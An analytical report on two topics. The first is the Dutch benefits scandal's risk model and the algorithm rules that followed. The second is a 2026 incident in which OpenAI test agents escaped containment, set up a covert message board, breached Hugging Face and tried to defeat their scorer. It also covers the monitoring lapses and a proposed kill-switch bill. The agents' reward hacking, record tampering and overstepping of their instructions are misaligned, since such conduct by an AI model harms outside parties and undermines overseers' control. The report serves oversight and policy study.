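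An official analysis from April 2022, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, shows that 21% of the childcare claimants whom the model selected for checks did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all claimants. Claimants without Dutch nationality were therefore about six times as likely as Dutch claimants to be selected. Part of the gap reflects income, since poorer families receive larger benefits and could owe more if a claim is wrong. The model's indicators also affected one another, so nobody can calculate the effect of nationality alone.

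The gap persisted after the authority dropped the nationality indicator. In one month of 2019, after the change, about 21% of the 1,000 claimants with the highest scores lacked Dutch nationality. The model also used how long a person had held a citizen service number, which is a short time for recent immigrants. Half of the selected childcare claimants had held their number for two years or less, while the median among all claimants was 28 years.

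### How many victims the model selected

From 2014 to 2019 the model selected 20,022 childcare claimants, and by January 2024 the government had recognised 4,451 of them as victims of the scandal, according to official figures in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims in total, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). On these counts, the model had selected about 10% of the victims at some point.

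This share is rough, partly because the two counts are almost two years apart. It leaves out 2013, for which the records are incomplete. It may also overstate the model's role, because a parent the model selected in one year could have got into trouble through a group investigation in another. But the model may have contributed to some group investigations. The finance ministry said in December 2021 that these did not use the model, but the 2022 analysis corrected this, because risk scores had also gone to a team that helped start such investigations.

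The number of victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. The government had accepted parents' word that they had received no warning before their benefits stopped, although its records showed that many had received one. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not establish a number without reassessing every file. If 20,000 is right and the model had selected none of those parents, the share of victims it selected rises to about 19%.

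A better way to judge the model's effect is to compare the people it selected with people selected in another way. The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, did this in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Its staff examined a sample of childcare claims that the model had selected and a sample that the agency had checked only because the amounts were large. Excluding a group chosen because they were recognised victims, victims had made 146 of the 500 claims in the model's sample and 145 of the 500 in the other.

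Staff also handled both groups in much the same way. The law required them to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of evidence. Among parents who had not fully answered a first letter, staff sent one to only 71 of 221 in the model's sample and 14 of 197 in the other. The agency was investigating itself, though two outside professors checked the study's design and results. The study is good evidence that the harsh treatment did not depend on the model, but it did not examine whether the selections, including the model's, were fair.

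### The case for putting the algorithm at the centre

In October 2021 Amnesty International published *Xenophobic machines*, a report on the model. Its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), said that racial profiling was "baked into the design" and that the authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents as a result. Amnesty was more careful in a question-and-answer document, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which described the model as a small but important and neglected part of the scandal.

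It was neglected partly because parliament had told the 2020 committee not to examine risk profiles that used nationality. News about data and algorithms then came quickly. The day after Amnesty's report, an MP asked the government to make the system public, and it did so a month later. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, when the data protection authority announced its fines that December, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination. In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The blacklist was a separate system, but a casual reader could easily have confused the two.

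Amnesty makes a strong case on discrimination. Under "all or nothing", a check could ruin a claimant, so a model that sent immigrants to be checked more often also put them at greater risk of ruin. The model may also have reinforced its own errors. The tax authority trained it on staff decisions about people on a watch list, whose claims staff always checked. If staff rejected a claim over a missing signature, the model could learn to rate similar claimants as risky.

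The argument does not explain why an error led to ruin. The tax authority was already demanding full repayment from parents in 2012, before the model existed, and most recognised victims do not appear among the people it selected. The model was a central cause of unequal treatment and a smaller cause of the debts. Someone who cares mainly about equal treatment can reasonably focus on the model, but it does not explain most of the false accusations.

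### The new rules on algorithms

In December 2022 the Dutch government launched a national algorithm register, a public website where agencies describe the algorithms they use. In January 2023 the data protection authority opened a unit to coordinate how Dutch regulators supervise algorithms. The government had also commissioned a method for assessing how an algorithm affects human rights. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a motion asking the government to require such assessments before agencies use algorithms to make or inform decisions about people.

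A register entry that listed nationality among the indicators could have alerted journalists and lawyers years before 2021. Parents had little chance of discovering that nationality was used, because one person's rejected claim does not reveal a pattern. Supervision would have helped if it had led to faster action. Using nationality this way was already illegal, but the data protection authority received a tip about second nationalities in April 2017 and did not finish its investigation until July 2020.

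An impact assessment works only if somebody acts on it. The model's data protection assessment stated that the age of a person's citizen service number was used to determine how long they had been in the Netherlands. The finance ministry did not specifically tell the data protection authority about this indicator until April 2022, long after the ministry had stopped using the model.

The scandal was also cited in the debate over the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva, two of Amnesty's policy staff, asked for a binding ban on using nationality and ethnicity data, or substitutes for them, in risk scoring by law enforcement. The final Act, adopted in 2024, contains no such general ban, but it classifies as high-risk the AI systems that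 authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits.

Under Article 27 of the Act, a public body must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It must describe how it will use the system, which groups that use may affect, what harm they could suffer, and how people will oversee the system. It must also explain what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The Act separately requires reports of serious incidents.

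The European Commission put public benefits on its high-risk list in April 2021, before Amnesty's report. The European Parliament added the fundamental rights assessment in 2023, when campaigners were already citing the Dutch affair. The affair may therefore have helped the assessment pass, but its influence is hard to separate from that of other cases and a longer campaign for such assessments.

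Article 27 of the EU AI Act would probably have covered the Dutch model. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not those that profile people, and the data protection authority found that the model did. The Act would probably not have covered the group investigations, in which staff used ordinary database searches and their own suspicions. A rule that a human must make the final decision would not have prevented the harm either, because the tax authority already followed one.

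### Changes to benefits law and legal protection

The most important safeguard, proportionate payments, began nearly two years before Amnesty published its report, so the later public focus on the algorithm cannot have distracted the government from that reform. In 2020 parliament also added the hardship clause that the cabinet had refused in 2004. The benefits agency later stopped using a letter that sent a reminder and immediately withdrew the benefit. It also deleted markers more than a year old that had automatically sent people's new claims to manual checks.

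Other changes depend on politicians and courts. In *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", House of Representatives, 2024), a second parliamentary committee of inquiry blamed all three branches of government and found that risk-based checks had violated the right to equal treatment. It recommended better-paid legal aid lawyers, looser conditions for subsidised legal aid, and a bigger budget for the data protection authority. It also wanted parliament to abolish the whole benefits system. The committee warned that the patterns behind the scandal were still in place and that something similar could happen again.

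| Safeguard | Biased selection by the model | Stopping benefits for whole groups | Reclaiming a full year's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register | Could expose the nationality indicator | Little effect unless agencies also list database searches | None |
| Human rights assessment | Could make the agency change or drop the model | None if it covers only the model | Could give warning if it also examines what happens after selection |
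| Algorithm supervision | Could detect and stop it | Could stop searches based on nationality | None |
| Proportionate payments | None | Reduces the resulting debts | Prevents it for small errors |
| Hardship clause | None | Can help in extreme cases | Can reduce the debt in extreme cases |
| Legal aid and stricter courts | Little effect while the selection stays secret | Could end unlawful stoppages sooner | Could have ended the practice years earlier |

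The algorithm rules therefore address the discrimination, but they are a weak response to the debts. Even if an algorithm register had led the tax authority to scrap the model in its first year, the available counts suggest that most victims would still have lost their benefits. Staff would also have had time to check other claims just as harshly. But proportionate payments alone would have left immigrants facing far more checks than other parents, with each check delaying money they needed.

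### The register and supervision in 2025 and 2026

Agencies still need to choose which claims to check because they receive too many to read them all. At the end of 2024, the benefits agency was testing a new selection model for housing benefit. It planned to finish a human rights assessment and tell parliament before using the model routinely. This is a real change from 2013, when the agency had no data department of its own and hardly any experience with such models.

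The register is still incomplete. After the data protection authority gave advice on automated selection, the cabinet concluded that agencies met the conditions to varying degrees and needed to improve. It added the advice to its guidance on algorithms and tried to get more risk-selection tools registered. Officials have also been considering whether each of these tools needs its own legal basis. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of the tools across the government, traces that question partly to the benefits scandal. A separate bill would prescribe a standard method for testing whether a government algorithm discriminates, and has gone out for public consultation. The method would address a weakness of the register, since an agency can describe an algorithm accurately without knowing that it is biased.

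Supervision under the AI Act has also been slow to start. Member states were supposed to designate their supervisors by August 2025, but the Netherlands missed the deadline. The rules on high-risk systems, including Article 27, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For systems that assess benefit claims, the rules would then apply from December 2027 at the latest.

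## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: what happened and how it was described

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wanted to measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had turned off some of the safeguards that normally make them refuse such requests.

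By early August people were describing the breach in at least four ways: as the act of a rogue AI, as a warning of worse to come, as a security lapse that OpenAI had made sound impressive, and as the result of a system pursuing its goal in a way nobody wanted. The two most detailed investigations came out on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. They show that OpenAI contained and monitored the models poorly, and that many of the models' agents went beyond their instructions after writing that they were doing so.

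### The alerts before the intrusion

In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, a model is given a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with tens of thousands of agents, separate copies of a model that each worked on one task and could run commands on a computer. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But they all fetched software from the same internal service, Artifactory, and agents learned to use it for other things.

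In its August report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when some agents in training runs got stuck on tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. One left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had a missing file, and others found the note and added their own. By May 26, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access around that time, but the report mentions no action in response.

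On June 26 agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to the test. They found agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. It continued for another week, until the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on July 4.

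On July 5, staff found an unauthorised administrator account and concluded that someone or something had taken over the service. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the known flaws. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at that point, although staff had identified it on June 27. Tests resumed on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

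OpenAI does not explain the decision of June 27. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so staff may have found the alert easy to dismiss. Restarting on July 7 made some sense if the problem was faulty software, which staff had repaired, but much less if the agents kept looking for ways around their limits, because they were then likely to find the next flaw too. To see this, someone had to connect what staff learned on June 27 with what they found on July 5. The nuclear industry failed in a similar way before Three Mile Island, when the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not reach the operators who needed it.

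### Inside Hugging Face

On July 10 agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. From July 11 to 13 the agents combined the credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. They went from running commands on one machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, and they downloaded four private collections of the company's code.

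The intrusion began on a Saturday. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company's AI-based monitoring detected it. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to the police. They knew the intruder was an AI system but did not know whose it was. When they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked their requests, so they used a freely available Chinese model on their own computers. They also changed their alerts so that serious ones would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that their weekend response had been slower than they wanted.

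Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a related test. The harm to customers was therefore far less than an intruder who wanted to do damage could have caused with the same access.

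OpenAI did not know of its own role during this time. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents that were now breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and staff began shutting down the test. While investigating, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after its own break-in, so on July 20 the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on July 21, eight days after the intrusion ended and 24 days after the first alert in June.

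OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of the reasoning its models write out as they work. It estimates that the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate about its own product, knowing what to look for. Also, the June 27 alert had come two weeks before the breach, so an earlier warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

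### What the agents were trying to do

The best evidence about the agents' motives comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, analysed about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning. They describe agents as believing or wanting things, which is shorthand for what the agents wrote and did.

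About 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of all the agents took part. But more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in, so an accurate description of how common the behaviour was needs both percentages.

Most of the agents that found the board had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI had given them more time to reason. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale to the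 public, but OpenAI had switched off the public version's safeguards for the test.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer they expected to check their work. News reports usually explained the attack as a search for the test's answers, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. After reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that correct flags would not be enough, because the scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness.

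Hundreds of the agents broke into another company's computers to defeat a scorer of that kind, but OpenAI was not using one. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The usual explanation was still partly right. Wijk and colleagues classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, but about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". According to both reports, the agents wanted a passing score they had not earned.

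The agents also wrote that they were exceeding their instructions, which told them to use only the specified weakness. Many noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One justified continuing by writing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. The investigators found three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human, but none that tried.

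### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research studied, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they saw were from July 7 or later. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate. These did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, or how well the company had investigated itself. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

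The records were too long to read, so the investigators had AI agents analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators found that the analysing agents made errors and often sided with the agents they were reviewing, and could not rule out deliberate deception. Fine distinctions between motives are therefore uncertain. Basic facts, such as the number of agents on the board, are more reliable because the investigators could check them against the messages.

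Because of the limits on the dates and questions, everything known about the June 27 alert, the July 5 discovery and the July 7 restart comes from OpenAI. The company has no obvious reason to invent facts that embarrass it, and it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, so what it has disclosed is probably accurate. But no investigator independent of OpenAI has examined whether it left anything out.

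### A rogue AI

The first headlines described the AI as rogue, as in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The word is accurate in that the agents ignored clear limits in their instructions. It is misleading if it suggests that they turned against their makers or pursued a purpose of their own, because they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. Some tampered with the records of their work, but when they gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

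The rogue AI story also leaves out the people at OpenAI, where staff had linked the June alert to the test and let the test continue. In Deborah Stone's terms, it is an intentional story with the machine as the culprit, and it draws attention to ways of stopping the machine.

### A warning shot

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, used the breach to renew its call for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

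Calling the breach a warning shot is a claim about the future, so the record of one incident can only partly test it, but some evidence supports it. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found that both cheating and attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common as training went on. It also found that agents in other tests had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on outside services. The breach was therefore an extreme case of behaviour that had appeared before.

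OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and a message board all at once. In preliminary experiments, the instructions it gives its commercial coding agents reduced attacks on outside systems during the test to less than a hundredth of the earlier rate. But OpenAI's customers may run far more agents than its testers do, and at a hundredth of the rate, a hundred times as many agents would cause the same number of attacks. The real number could be much lower, because customers' ordinary work gives agents fewer reasons to hack than ExploitGym does, but nobody can estimate it from the published evidence.

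### A security lapse described as a marvel

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, wrote the best-known version of the third description, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She identified three narratives in the first week of reaction. People who admire AI attributed the breach to how good OpenAI's models were. They included Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who found it "quite mind-blowing". People worried about extinction, such as Miotti, gave the same explanation but drew the opposite lesson. Security specialists blamed the humans. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

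Klonick largely sided with the specialists. She added that OpenAI had described its own failure in a way that advertised its product, because customers who read an apology for a model so capable that it hacked a real company by accident also learn how powerful the model is. She used the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. She argued that this framing leads legislators to write laws against an all-powerful machine when they should require companies to report incidents, submit to audits and pay for the harm they cause.

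Klonick published on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's full report, and much of what came out later supports her. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its test environment "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. It described the breach as "unprecedented" and the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The announcement told readers a good deal about what the models could do but very little about what the staff had done, and it did not mention the June alert, the takeover that staff discovered on July 5, or the decision to restart.

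Her conclusion that "someone left the door open" is less accurate. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which take skill to find. OpenAI's mistake was to rely so heavily on one shared service, and then to send agents back to it two days after learning that agents had taken it over. The agents' abilities were not hype either. Hundreds of them carried out a fast, coordinated attack, according to both Hugging Face's logs and the METR and Redwood investigation.

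Klonick also wrote that her reforms require people to believe only that AI companies are "ordinary firms that cut corners". That belief may be enough to justify rules on containment, but it does not explain why the agents kept trying to get out. Better containment would probably have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had models that break their instructions when a task is impossible and other agents are doing the same. Companies sell agents to work on real systems outside test environments, so customers also need to know how the agents behave without containment.

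### The genie

The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the models to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher would hate. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that people can never fully specify a goal, so AI systems will always be able to follow the words of a request while defeating its purpose.

This description covers more of the record than the others because it includes both the people who set the goal and the machine that pursued it. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, calling the agents' behaviour "reward hacking", which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended.

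But Schneier also wrote that the model "didn't understand the difference" between solving the problems and stealing the solutions, so it took the easier path. The agents' reasoning contradicts this, since many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task. The attack also wasn't the easier path, because the agents already had an easy way to pass and rejected it only because they thought the scorer would catch them. In July, Schneier also guessed that the unreleased model was almost certainly GPT-6. OpenAI said on July 28 that it was a research prototype never meant for release.

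The mistaken belief that the models misread their instructions makes clearer instructions look like the remedy, although Schneier doubted that they would help for long. The instructions had ruled out other methods, and agents spent days looking for ways around the rule. OpenAI's review of earlier training suggests a different cause. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it for a correct answer. Repeated rewards like this teach a model that breaking the rules of a task can earn a reward. If so, companies would need to change what they reward during training and check more carefully for cheating.

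Schneier then argued that kill switches, export controls and limits on access are futile, because freely available models could carry out the same attacks. The breach is weak evidence for this, since the attack involved only OpenAI's models. Hugging Face used a freely available model to read the attacker's logs, but that is a different task from breaking in.

### How the coverage changed

For the first five days, the press described an unknown attacker. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Readers could reasonably have imagined that criminals were behind the agent.

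OpenAI's announcement the next day attributed the breach to a test that had gone wrong rather than to criminals. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into machine learning company Hugging Face* said the model had been looking for answers to a test problem, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) presented the hack as an accident in its headline. Both followed OpenAI's account closely because the company was almost the only source on what had happened inside its systems. By July 24, AI executives were demanding more details, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date.

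Hugging Face published its timeline of the breach at the end of July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the 23-page timeline with OpenAI's brief update. The timeline greatly improved public knowledge of how the agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems, but it repeated the explanation that they had come to steal solutions. Hugging Face could see what the agents did and which files they took, but OpenAI had the records of their reasoning.

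On August 5, OpenAI staff disclosed in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that the message board dated back to May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, turns the talk into a chronology. It includes the July 4 outage and the repairs that followed, but not the June 27 alert. The word "accidental" fairly describes what OpenAI's staff intended, but it fits the agents badly and makes the breach sound harder to foresee than it was.

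The reports of August 26 corrected several of these points. Forlini (2026) reported that the agents had mainly been trying to fool the scorer, though her headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still used the phrase "rogue AI". She also criticised OpenAI's monitoring and noted that the company had still not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Breached.company (2026), a small site that covers security breaches, corrected its July story, which had described a single agent working over one weekend.

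The correction about motive attracted attention because it was strange, but it matters little for choosing safeguards. Stronger isolation, or a rule that staff must stop a test after a serious alert, would have worked equally well whether the agents were looking for answers or for information about the scorer. The news about June 27 matters much more, because OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the intrusion and its staff decided to carry on. The public learned this 35 days after members of Congress introduced the first bill in response to the breach.

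## What lawmakers proposed after the Hugging Face breach

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, members of the US House introduced two bills on advanced AI. More bills followed in the autumn, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. By then the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from the largest AI companies, and Australia was planning new rules after an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal.

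Both July bills grew out of texts written before anyone in Congress could have known about the breach. The better-known bill mainly covers models that companies sell, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never released. Some later proposals match the facts of the breach more closely.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It would apply to companies that ran such a system, offered it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

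Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts and kinds of use. The department would also consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup. These matter because suddenly switching off a model that a hospital or power company relies on could itself cause harm.

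The department could order such measures only after a "covered incident". A model might interfere with a lawful instruction to shut down, or hide its abilities or actions from a monitoring system. It might do something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Or it might escape control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its own safety restrictions. None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its weaknesses.)

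Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident had occurred. The response would have to be proportionate, but it could go as far as a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and the department would inspect the company to check that it had complied. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, though the request would not suspend the order, and it could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

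Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. After 25 days of defiance, the fines could equal a year's qualifying revenue for a company that just met the $500 million threshold.

Companies would also have to report a covered incident to the department within 15 days of learning of it, but the bill does not require anyone to tell the victim. Freedom of information laws would not apply to the nonpublic details, and the department would have to report to Congress only if it issued an order.

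### A draft dated July 13

Every page of the draft on Lieu's website is stamped "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)". The intrusion ended that day, but Hugging Face did not disclose it until July 16, and OpenAI did not realise until July 20 that its own models were responsible, so the drafters cannot have written the text in response to the breach. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* pointed out the date, but its headline is wrong about the order, because the sponsors introduced the bill ten days after the intrusion ended.

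The sponsors' announcement, however, linked the bill to the breach. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the breach as proof that the danger is "no longer theoretical" and presents the bill as addressing the problems the breach caused. News outlets repeated this account. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) described the shutdown requirement as a way to prevent similar hacking. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reported that the proposal followed reports of the breach, but only the bill's introduction came after those reports. Its text was written earlier.

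The bill was therefore a ready-made proposal, much like the computer crime bills that Congress had considered before *WarGames*. The breach brought it attention, and Lieu and Moran did nothing improper by using the news to promote it. But they had two days after OpenAI's admission to remove the exclusion for tests, the clause that mattered most to the breach, and the introduced version still contains it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

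The announcement also cites an episode from June, which the drafters could have known about. Researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, and the Commerce Department then used an export law to block access to it and to a related model, according to The Next Web. The bill would give the government a power designed for blocking access to models. On a plain reading, however, that power might not have applied in June either, because the bill does not list getting around a model's safeguards as an incident unless it leads to one of the listed harms or failures.

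### Whether the bill reaches the breach

Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes such tests and covers systems that companies offer to others. This is probably the right reading of the bill, but its wording leaves some room for argument.

The requirement that a company sell the model is the weaker obstacle. If each model had to earn $500 million in the previous calendar year, one launched in March would not be covered until at least the following January, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended. A court might therefore count a company's revenue from all its large models, and the law would then cover OpenAI even when it was running a prototype. In addition, about 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The department could settle the question when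 it updates the definitions each year, since the bill requires it to consider companies whose work could advance cyberattack capabilities.

The exclusion for tests is harder to overcome. The government's lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's computers, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit and that the agents were still trying to pass their assigned tasks. The department could not settle this question by rule, because its power to update definitions does not cover the definition of an incident.

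Excluding some test failures from the reporting requirement makes sense. Companies provoke failures in tests so they can correct them. If they had to report every one, officials would receive far more reports than they could read, and companies would have a reason to test less. Excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would avoid both problems and still require a report of the breach.

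### The decision to stop

OpenAI already had a shutdown capability, so rewriting the exclusion would not add a missing safeguard. Its staff shut down Artifactory, the service that the agents had taken over, on July 5 and began shutting down the test on July 19. They could have ended the test after the alert of June 27, but saw no need. In a statement quoted by CFO Dive, OpenAI said it was strengthening its "containment, monitoring, access controls, and evaluation practices", but did not list a better way to switch models off.

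An outside authority might have decided differently on June 27, but it would have needed to know about the alert first. If the bill had been law in 2026 and had covered tests and training, and if OpenAI had used the full 15 days each time, its reports would have arrived as follows.

| What OpenAI's staff had noticed | When | Report due | Compared with the intrusion of July 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
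| Agents leaving notes and reaching the internet | About May 26 | About June 10 | A month before it began |
| Agents getting into other parts of OpenAI's network | June 27 | July 12 | On its second day |
| An unknown intruder in control of Artifactory | July 5 | July 20 | A week after it ended |
| OpenAI's own models inside Hugging Face | July 20 | August 4 | Three weeks after it ended |

Only the May events would have led to a report in time, and an official would then have had to see a danger in them that OpenAI's team had missed. The last deadline falls two weeks after OpenAI publicly announced the breach. A shorter deadline would have helped with the June alert only if the staff had thought the alert worth reporting, and they had just decided that it did not justify stopping a test.

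### Replies and objections

The bill's supporters can answer that it is meant for worse incidents too. The sponsors' announcement says it also covers future cases in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". In the same document, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, points out that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If a model did this while millions of people were using it, a shutdown method the company had already prepared could matter a great deal. The breach provides little evidence about such a case, because OpenAI's staff could just end the test.

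The causes of the breach could also produce an incident outside a test, because agents that have learned to break rules may attack outside systems while working for OpenAI's customers. A shutdown order could then limit the damage. Like the evacuation plans that followed Three Mile Island, the kill switch would have done almost nothing in the incident its supporters cite, but it could reduce the harm from a later one. This is a reasonable argument for the bill, though a more modest one than the claim that the bill addresses the problems at Hugging Face.

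The requirement would probably add little today. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, is right that no law guarantees that companies can shut their most powerful systems down. But companies already have internal safeguards, access controls and monitoring, as Virtualization & Cloud Review correctly observes. The benefit could grow as other businesses come to depend on a few models and switching one off becomes expensive.

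Critics on both left and right worry about who would hold the shutdown power. The Next Web calls this the harder question, since the power would go to the Department of Homeland Security under President Trump. Charles (2026) warned in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". That overstates the department's freedom to act, because it would have to find that an incident had occurred, act in proportion, report to Congress and defend itself in court. But the definition of lost control is broad enough to include a model that disobeys an instruction in any "high-stakes context". The department would also hear the first appeal against its own order, and an appeal it did not answer within five days would fail. An administration with a grudge against a company could seriously harm that company before a court ruled.

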